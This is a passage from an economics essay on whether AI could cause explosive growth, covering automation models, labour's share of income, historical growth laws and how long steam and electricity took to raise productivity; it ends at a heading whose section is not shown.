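The 18 percent growth rate follows from the numbers Korinek and Suh chose. In their fully automated economy, a unit of capital produces half its own value each year, and 10 percent of it wears out. People respond to such high returns by saving 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18 percent. If people saved 25 percent, growth would be 2.5 percent. Korinek and Suh present the simulations as illustrations, and the growth rate should not be taken as a forecast.

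Their findings on wages are more informative. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, while new capital makes their labour more valuable, and the wage depends on which happens faster. With their parameters, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as firms automate less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows that growth. Above 18 percent, wages fall until a worker earns no more than it costs to use a machine for the same job. I calculate from their starting values that this is a fall of nearly two-thirds.

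In the business-as-usual scenario, where firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century. Firms would have to automate more than 18 times as fast to cause the collapse.

Two extensions change the wage result in opposite directions. If machines also automate research, wages eventually rise without limit along with output. If production needs a mineral in fixed supply that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and growth eventually stops. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they did not model them together.

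### Labour has more uses than land had

Labour includes welding, nursing, teaching and arguing in court, so a substitute for it has to do far more than a substitute for land, which supplied food, fuel, fodder and fibres. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work partly answers this objection, because machines have to take over only the bottleneck work for growth to continue.

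In his model, machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power. Nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, because firms would switch to the machine if the wage were higher. Wages can still be good, but they stop rising with output, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

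Coal replaced land as a source of fuel but not of food, yet land's output elasticity still fell by almost half, partly because Britain could import grain. AI might likewise make labour much less important without doing every job. But the world as a whole has nowhere from which to import the remaining labour.

AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Trammell and Korinek cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. Progress in robotics has been slower.

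This unevenness suggests an intermediate stage. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first phase in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace them. Output could rise a lot, because many workers are far less productive than the best ones. But this would ease the labour limit without removing it, as better farming did with the land limit, because each factory would still need people.

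Computing power is another constraint on premise 4. If computing capacity started at enough for 10 million virtual workers and grew at the rate Trammell and Korinek report, it would take a little under three and a half years to support as many as the US labour force, about 165 million. If each virtual worker needed ten times as much computation, reaching that number would take almost three years longer. The virtual workers would also have to be able to do people's jobs, most of which are not research.

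### What labour's share of income shows

As land lost its importance in England, rents fell from about 2.3 times total wages to 0.8 times over a century. Labour's share of US output has fallen far less. It was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported, and 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Each figure was, at the time, the lowest since the series began in 1947. GDN Online attributes the share's decades-long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation.

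The recent drop could be an early effect of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that US business output rose 1.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while hours worked rose 0.3 percent, and lists AI, greater efficiency and better allocation of workers as possible reasons. A fall of less than one percentage point in three quarters is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

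Labour's share of income is also not a simple measure of how much AI an economy uses, because more AI can raise or lower it. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, more AI makes workers scarcer relative to machines and their share rises. Workers can gain even when their share falls. With the paper's preferred numbers, 10 percent more AI raises wages by 0.35 percent and output by 1.38 percent.

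New kinds of work could stop the decline. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset it. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can keep offsetting automation, because people have a finite set of abilities, and once machines have all of them, they can do the new tasks too.

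A stable labour share of income would be weak evidence that labour will remain essential. Trammell and Korinek find no sign in data up to 2025 that capital has become a close substitute for labour, but they point out that if automated research sets off that change, there will be little warning in ordinary statistics.

### The labour inside AI

Measuring both the AI sector's share of the economy and how much labour goes into everything the sector needs would give earlier evidence. An AI sector that made up 4 percent of the economy and employed nobody would lower the national labour share by only about two percentage points. Growth would still depend on labour as much as before if the sector were huge but needed as many workers per dollar as other industries.

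Labour content has to include the wages that suppliers pay. Suppose a customer pays an AI company $100. The company pays $20 in wages and $60 to a data centre. The data centre pays $3 in wages and $35 for chips and electricity, and the producers of the chips and electricity pay $12 in wages. Wages total $35, so the labour content is 35 percent, although the AI company's own payroll is 20 percent of its revenue.

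The best figures for the size of the AI sector are rough. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment and software, much of it unrelated to AI, was about 4 percent of US GDP in 2025. After subtracting imports, the paper attributes about a fifth of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to this investment. The three largest public clouds had revenue of around $350 billion over four quarters, including conventional services, and that total was growing by well over 20 percent a year.

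Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of the labour content of the whole supply chain. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the information and communication industry as a stand-in and finds that, in three regions in 2020, the industry's labour share was only 1.8 to 8.3 percentage points below that of the whole economy. By this measure, AI depends on workers almost as much as other industries do. But the figures predate the boom in data centres and cover only the industry's own workers.

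By contrast, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips in a data centre costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at quoted prices. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs come to about $0.2 million a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the rent. Almost all the remaining rent pays for equipment or becomes profit.

But such a low figure could understate AI's dependence on labour. A few firms with high profit margins dominate chip design and manufacturing. Their high prices reduce the fraction of revenue that goes to wages, but not the number of engineers needed to make a chip. Many of the workers are also abroad, since Asian factories make most of the chips and the United States imports many of its servers from Mexico and Vietnam. A useful measure would count these workers and compare wages with costs rather than with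 revenue. A steady fall in that ratio as production expanded would be the sign that AI was becoming less dependent on labour.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect growth of more than 30 percent a year if AI can do nearly all work. Companies could add digital workers quickly, automated research could speed up further research, and rapid automation could cause a large one-off jump in output even if some tasks stayed human. They then judge how likely each of nine objections is to rule out such growth.

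| Objection | Likelihood that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely |
| Another input, such as land or energy, becomes the limit | Unlikely |
| Automation spreads slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control or rely on | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer things made or done by people | Very unlikely |
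| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws set a limit | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, given such AI, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. Several objections that are each unlikely to be right can together bring the odds to about even. For example, if five independent objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 56 percent. They note, however, that the actual objections are not independent, because very capable AI would help overcome several of them at once.

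Their reply to the objection about human preferences is one of the stronger ones. They calculate that output could still rise eightfold even if people insisted on human work for a quarter of all tasks and other goods were poor substitutes for it. Their reply on regulation is weaker because, as they acknowledge, there are few if any past cases of governments trying to stop a technology that could have raised output tenfold.

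### What would stay scarce

Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate a 40 percent chance that a new limit will appear before growth accelerates tenfold. They base this on the period since the agricultural era, in which growth accelerated about thirtyfold and one new limit, slow population growth, took hold. They then lower the estimate after looking at particular inputs, which is sensible because a single past case is consistent with almost any probability.

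A simple formula from Trammell and Korinek shows how much depends on the share of income that fixed inputs earn. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, then in the long run

growth rate = growth of total factor productivity / share of fixed inputs

If productivity grows by 1 percent a year and labour, which earns 65 percent of income, is the fixed input, the economy grows by about 1.5 percent a year. If only natural resources are fixed, the same productivity growth produces economic growth of 20 percent a year when resources earn 5 percent of income, and 10 percent a year when they earn 10 percent. Growth stops in the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a scarce mineral because they assume no technological progress apart from automation.

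Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in that share. The energy people use is less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. The "rare earth" metals in electronics are widespread, though in low concentrations, so people can extract more with enough energy. Erdil and Besiroglu add that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Output could therefore grow more than fiftyfold before land had to be used more efficiently, but at 30 percent growth a year it would reach that limit in about 16 years.

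Fast growth could also make resources a tighter limit. Studies cited by Trammell and Korinek find that energy is very hard to replace in the short run and much easier to replace over longer periods. England had well over a century to adapt its industries to coal, but an economy that doubled every few years would have far less time to find substitutes. The resource share could rise well above 5 percent in the meantime.

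Chips are scarce now, but their supply can grow. At the rents Carpinelli and colleagues report, a rack in constant use would earn back its cost in under a year, which suggests that demand far exceeds supply. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once factories have made enough of it. That may take a while, since an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on expertise that is hard to copy. AI chips also need memory modules, which only a few manufacturers make.

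If labour and chips both became plentiful, the limit on growth would be how fast factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposes calculating this speed from government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. For comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu observe that China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15 percent in its best years, half the rate they call explosive.

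Forethought expects a lack of physical infrastructure for experiments to delay some kinds of technological progress. More laboratories would help, but they wouldn't speed up experiments that have to be done one after another. If a project consists of a year of analysis and a year of testing, AI that does the analysis instantly only doubles the project's speed. A five-year test of how a material ages still takes five years, unless researchers find a reliable way to simulate or accelerate it.

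## How large an acceleration the precedent supports

Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the paper on the nine objections to explosive growth, told Hear This Idea (2024) that growth has sped up by roughly that much since the farming era. Income per person now rises by about 2 percent a year at the technological frontier, meaning in countries that cannot grow by copying richer ones. Ten times that is 20 percent, which would double income in less than four years. Inferring from the past that growth could speed up this much again requires both that growth really rose about tenfold and that a multiple is the right measure to apply to a modern economy.

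### How much British growth rose

*Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy 2026) gives the figures behind the tenfold claim. British income per person grew 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, about 15 times as fast. Income doubles in about 990 years at the first rate and in 68 years at the second.

That multiple is very sensitive to the starting rate because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If growth started at Broadberry's estimate of 0.13 percent a year for 1086 to 1700, it rose only eightfold. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth was zero before the 1660s, which makes the multiple infinite. But all three estimates put the increase in growth at 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points.

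The change was also slower than historians once believed. In 1982 the economic historian Knick Harley published a new index of industrial production in which growth between 1760 and 1830 was about a third slower than in the standard figures. The older indexes had given too much weight to cotton and overseas trade, the fastest-growing parts of the economy. Suppose cotton output grows 8 percent a year and all other output 1 percent. Total growth is 2.75 percent if cotton makes up a quarter of the index, but 1.7 percent if it makes up a tenth. Nicholas Crafts concluded that national income had also grown more slowly than previously thought. On recent estimates, output per worker grew a little under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770.

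This slower early growth was widely accepted by the time of Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, and some historians wanted to drop the term "Industrial Revolution" altogether. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* (2024) describes a more abrupt change, in which efficiency growth rose from close to zero before 1800 to modern rates by 1860.

By Clancy's dates, British growth took nearly two centuries, from 1652 to 1850, to move from its old rate to its new one. If the rate climbed steadily over that period, it doubled about every 51 years. At that pace, frontier growth would take about half a century to rise from 2 percent to 4 percent and about 120 years to reach 10 percent. A tenfold acceleration within a decade or two would be much faster than Britain's.

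### Fitting a law to all of history

Another acceleration would be easier to believe in if the British one belonged to a longer pattern. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed such a pattern. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land feed more people, and the larger population then has still more ideas. The growth rate therefore rises with the size of the population:

growth rate = s × (population)^B

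where s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so a population that took 1,000 years to double would take 500 years for the next doubling, then 250, and would become infinite after 2,000 years in total.

Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and tested how well the size of the population at each date explained its growth until the next. With data up to 1960, the estimate of B was 1.22. Taken literally, any B above zero means that the population becomes infinite at some date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of data and calculated that this would happen on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. The feedback from population size to growth weakened as people grew richer, and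 births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer's version included corrections for the slowdown.

The economist Robin Hanson instead treats history as a few long eras of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits three such eras to estimates of world output since two million BC.

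| Era | Doubling time of world output | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as an earlier one, the economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought this jump might come within a century.

This forecast depends heavily on how the model combines the eras. When Hanson added up four eras of growth instead, the same data gave a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In the preferred version, the industrial era would already have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming. A doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of 11.6 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near, and its doubling from 2000 took 19 years.

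The most careful of these exercises, the economist David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), applies an equation like Kremer's to world output and adds random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can change the later path of output. The preferred version starts in 10,000 BC and estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Since the last doubling took 19 years, the next would take 13 and the one after that 9, and infinitely many would occur before about 2060. In the full model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

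Roodman reads the result as a sign that steady growth may be less stable than it looks, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks output could rise enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. When his model includes natural resources that production uses up, output accelerates and then falls to zero.

### Reasons for doubt

Estimates of world output as far back as 10,000 BC combine population figures, which are partly guesswork, with an assumption that most people lived near subsistence. When Roodman lowers the early figures by up to a factor of 2.7, or raises them by as much, the median date moves only between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors all in one direction would have little effect on the date, but errors that vary from one millennium to the next could still make a series of jumps look like a smooth curve. The median date is 2022 when Roodman uses another researcher's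 output series and ends it in 2000.

The curve also fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. Growth in the century after 1820 was faster than the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1960 has been slower. The fit is worse for income per person, the quantity behind the tenfold claim. For most of history, world output grew mainly because population did, so a model of total output provides little evidence about how fast income per person can grow.

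Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this literature, doubts that a single law fits at all. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the idea that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy and finds less reason than the idea's proponents do to expect an explosion. Roodman replied in a comment on Garfinkel's post that rejecting exact proportionality (B = 1) settles little, because growth accelerates without limit at any B above zero. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't address the possibility that history consists of separate eras, in which growth could stay steady for a very long time between jumps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, which seems fair. Whether growth follows a single law or separate eras matters for AI, because under a single law size alone should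 eventually bring faster growth, whereas with separate eras forecasters have to identify what would cause the next jump.

The most reliable data are evidence against a large acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the internet. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a post on Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the inventions after 1870 created an entirely different world within fifty years, yet the growth statistics for those years contain nothing extreme. A technology can therefore transform daily life without raising growth above its usual range.

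### Clancy's test

A common reply to people who find 20 percent growth unbelievable is that someone in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as unbelievable. Clancy tests this reply by asking how unusual a tenfold increase in the growth rate would have looked at the time.

Ten times the old average of 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent, which a decent harvest after a poor one could produce. Suppose yearly growth followed a bell curve around 0.07 percent with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. Growth would then have been at least 0.7 percent in about 45 percent of years. In a modern economy with average growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points, 20 percent growth in a year would practically never happen. These standard deviations are invented, but Clancy finds in the data that years with ten times the average growth rate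 were relatively common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now.

Clancy then measures the acceleration in standard deviations and applies the result to the present:

new growth = current growth + (rise in British growth / old standard deviation) × modern standard deviation

With the invented numbers, the British rise of 0.95 points is 0.19 standard deviations, which is equivalent to 0.38 points today. Clancy's real data give growth of about 2.8 percent a year for frontier economies.

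The table shows how much the answer depends on what one carries over from Britain, starting from growth of 2 percent.

| What stays the same | New growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The multiple (about 15) | 29% | 2.7 years |
| The rise in percentage points (0.95) | 3% | 24 years |
| The rise in standard deviations (Clancy) | 2.8% | 25 years |

The standard deviation is the right unit for answering the point about disbelief. A merchant in 1700 had lived through many years of 1 percent growth, but nobody in a rich country today has lived through a year of 20 percent growth caused by new technology.

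The scaling is much harder to defend as a forecast, because its prediction depends partly on medieval weather, which has no bearing on what AI can do. If English harvests had been twice as erratic, the same Industrial Revolution would have amounted to half as many standard deviations, and the predicted acceleration today would be half as large.

Year-to-year variation is also a poor guide, because the novelty after 1800 was sustained growth. Income per person rose by about 90 percent between 1850 and 1913, while 63 years at the old rate would have added less than 5 percent. Crafts and Mills describe British growth before 1913 as fluctuations around a trend, so good and bad years tended to cancel out. Averaged over fifty years, the old growth rate would therefore have varied far less, and the Industrial Revolution would look like a much sharper break. Modern growth also varies less over fifty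 years, so it's unclear whether the forecast would be above or below 2.8 percent.

Growth theory gives some support to using a multiple, since growth in Trammell and Korinek's formula becomes 13 times as fast if natural resources replace labour as the fixed input. But that multiple comes from today's income shares and an assumption about what AI can replace, not from Britain's fifteenfold rise.

### Which past to start from

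Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), reduces the disagreement to a choice between two baselines, but does not say which to prefer. One is the last 150 years, in which growth at the frontier has been a steady 2 percent a year and income has doubled every 35 years. The other is all of history, in which the doubling time of the world economy has shrunk from about 100,000 years to a few decades.

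The two baselines can both be accurate, since the first measures income per person in one country and the second measures total world output. Growth was able to accelerate over the long run because extra output supported extra people, who had extra ideas. That loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. If output could buy machines that do the work of people, including research, the loop would start again and the longer history would become the better guide. If AI falls well short of that, there is little reason to abandon the 150-year record. The choice of baseline therefore depends mostly on premise 4 and can't be settled from historical growth rates.

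### Current forecasts

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and three colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on US output in three scenarios, which assume that AI takes over different amounts of cognitive work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published the paper in September 2026. Korinek now leads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI.

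| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Yearly GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Extreme change | 32% higher | 15.4% |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers implied roughly the middle scenario.

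The 15.4 percent is the growth rate during a burst of automation, in a model that stops in 2030, so it is not directly comparable to the tenfold acceleration of the historical argument, though the two look similar. The British acceleration mattered because it lasted, whereas automating a block of tasks raises output once, and growth then falls back unless something else sustains it. In this model, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work that AI cannot do. However, the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, either of which could make growth faster or longer-lasting. It also omits recessions and financial crises.

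Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, partly because automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Even their baseline is well above the 3 percent that comes from adding the rise in Britain's growth rate to today's rate.

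Other forecasts vary widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned annual growth of 10 to 15 percent, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts the research group Epoch AI, which thinks growth could exceed 20 percent under certain conditions, with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years. Most of this disagreement is about how much work AI will take over and how soon, and estimates of medieval growth can't settle that.

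Growth so far gives the high forecasts little support. According to OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), labour productivity growth in the G7 countries averaged only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. As of July 2026, it reported no decisive evidence that such a transformation had begun.

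## How long new technology took to raise productivity

Steam and electricity spread for decades before they did much for productivity, so weak productivity growth so far does not rule out a large effect from AI, though it is not evidence for one either. Comparing the speed of different technologies requires distinguishing four dates: when someone invented the technology, when customers first paid for it, when most potential users had adopted it, and when it measurably raised productivity. Setting ChatGPT's first two months beside steam's first century, for example, compares early use of one technology with the productivity effects of another.

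### Steam, from the first engine to the payoff

Newcomen's pumping engine had paying customers soon after 1712, and Watt patented his more efficient engine in 1769, but wide adoption took much longer. Even in 1830, when steam supplied as much power as water, engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farming and most services hardly used it.

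*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimates how much steam added to output per worker. A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses and that needs further inventions and reorganisation to deliver its benefits. The contribution from greater use of steam is the growth in steam power per worker multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew 4.3 percent a year, but engines' share of income was only 0.1 percent, so the contribution was 0.004 percentage points a year. Steam also added to output by becoming cheaper, which freed resources for other uses. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

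| Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Over the whole 150 years, these contributions add up to about 23 percent more output per worker, but only a twentieth of that gain had come by 1830. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's patent and steam's main effect at about 80 years, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts the peak about 100 years after the patent. These figures roughly match the start and end of the peak period, 1850 to 1870. Counting from Newcomen's engine adds another 57 years.

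Railways contributed to growth much sooner. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and within twenty years railways were adding more to growth than all stationary steam engines. But nearly all of that early contribution came from the capital invested in railways, which by 1855 was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. Large gains in the efficiency of running trains came after 1850.

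These estimates do not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. They leave out coal's effect on the importance of land, since the calculation includes only capital and labour as inputs. They also exclude improvements that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. They were probably larger afterwards, when the Corliss engine gave factories a steadier supply of power, so including them would make the late gains even larger relative to the early ones.

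### Why owners waited

Steam power was expensive for a long time. In a textile mill near Manchester, one horsepower of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so many mills kept their waterwheels. The cost then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Engines became more fuel-efficient mostly because they used higher steam pressure. Watt's engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century about 5, and those of the early twentieth century about 2.

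High-pressure steam engines needed better boilers. Arthur Woolf was building high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, where they were worthwhile because coal was so expensive for tin miners. In textile mills, the engines were not worth their cost until after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines after 1850, once advances in the theory of heat had explained why they saved fuel.

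Electricity faced a different obstacle, which the economist Paul David described in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". In 1900, about twenty years after the light bulb and the first power stations, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to Pethokoukis's (2023) summary, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) finds that electricity had overtaken steam in American factories by 1920 and that electric motors made up 78 percent of power capacity in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

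In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, since the walls no longer had to support the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others.

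Most owners had a good reason to wait. Suppose an old factory costs $80 to run for every ton it produces, while a new electric factory costs $60 to run plus $30 a ton to pay for the building. Someone building a first factory would choose electricity, because a new factory of the old type would cost $110 a ton, including the same $30 for the building. But an owner who has already paid for an old factory would raise costs from $80 to $90 a ton by replacing it. It makes sense for that owner to wait until the old building wears out or electricity gets much cheaper. The necessary skills were also scarce. David notes that each kind of factory needed its own design, and that architects and electrical engineers had to learn to design them on real projects.

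The productivity gains were large when they came. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year relative to capital and labour for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

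Electricity was probably not the only cause of the productivity surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping experienced workers, who were also better suited to the new factories. Electric power had also become cheaper as regional utilities built large power stations. The technology alone therefore did not determine the four-decade delay between the first power stations and the surge. Without the change in the labour market, the surge might have been weaker or later.

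### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business costs money before it brings any benefit, and the accounts record little of what the money buys. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this makes productivity look lower than it is in the early years of a general-purpose technology and higher than it is later.

A hypothetical factory has 100 workers who make goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the production line instead, and output falls to $9 million a year. Official productivity drops by 10 percent because it doesn't count the new design, which costs $2 million in lost output. When the ten workers return to production, the new line makes goods worth $11 million a year, and official productivity jumps by 22 percent. But if the design has to earn a normal return of 10 percent a year, $200,000 of that output is a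 return on the uncounted investment, and the true productivity gain over the original level is about 8 percent.

As long as the recorded inputs stay the same, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

(hidden capital's share of income × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment's share of output × growth of hidden investment)

The second term is larger at first, while firms rapidly increase their spending on reorganisation. Once that spending levels off, the hidden capital keeps growing and the error changes sign. The error disappears when both have stabilised.

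Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden capital from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for know-how and good organisation even when accountants do not record them. By their estimate, American productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. This implies that true productivity grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than reported over that period, largely because of software. The effect of AI was still small but growing. The method is less reliable for AI today because high share prices can also come from market power or excessive optimism.

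A more basic problem with using the J-curve to explain weak productivity growth is that a technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same for years as one that never will. Direct evidence from businesses is therefore more useful. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity at first. A method meant to separate cause from correlation gave a loss of about 44 percent, but this estimate applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical.

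The early users that survived then grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Older plants suffered most of the losses, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before. There were real costs as well as ones the accounts hid, since plants also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show how quickly businesses adapt to language models, which need less specialised equipment. But old factories also held back electrification, which suggests that new firms may matter more than reforming existing ones.

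### Whether the lags have shortened

New technologies now reach most countries much sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

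| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until it reached a country |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

On average, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology first appeared, so it halves about every 62 years. In rich countries, where lags were already shorter, halving takes about a century. Some of the recent shortening is an artefact of the data ending in 2023. A country that gets a 2009 technology after twenty years, in 2029, is not yet counted.

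These lags measure when a technology arrived, not how heavily it was used. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as rich ones. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) finds that poor countries caught up in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. For mobile networks, even the measure of use overstates it, because it counts everyone within range of a signal.

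The delay before productivity rises also seems to have shortened, from 80 years or more for steam to about 40 for electricity. Computers were faster still. On Crafts's figures, computers, software and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period, even though the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts could not do for steam engines. Without that adjustment, the computing figure would still be close to 0.5, against 0.38 for steam at its peak. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that AI will raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, though perhaps not spectacularly. Three technologies are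 too few to extrapolate from with confidence.

### Four dates for AI

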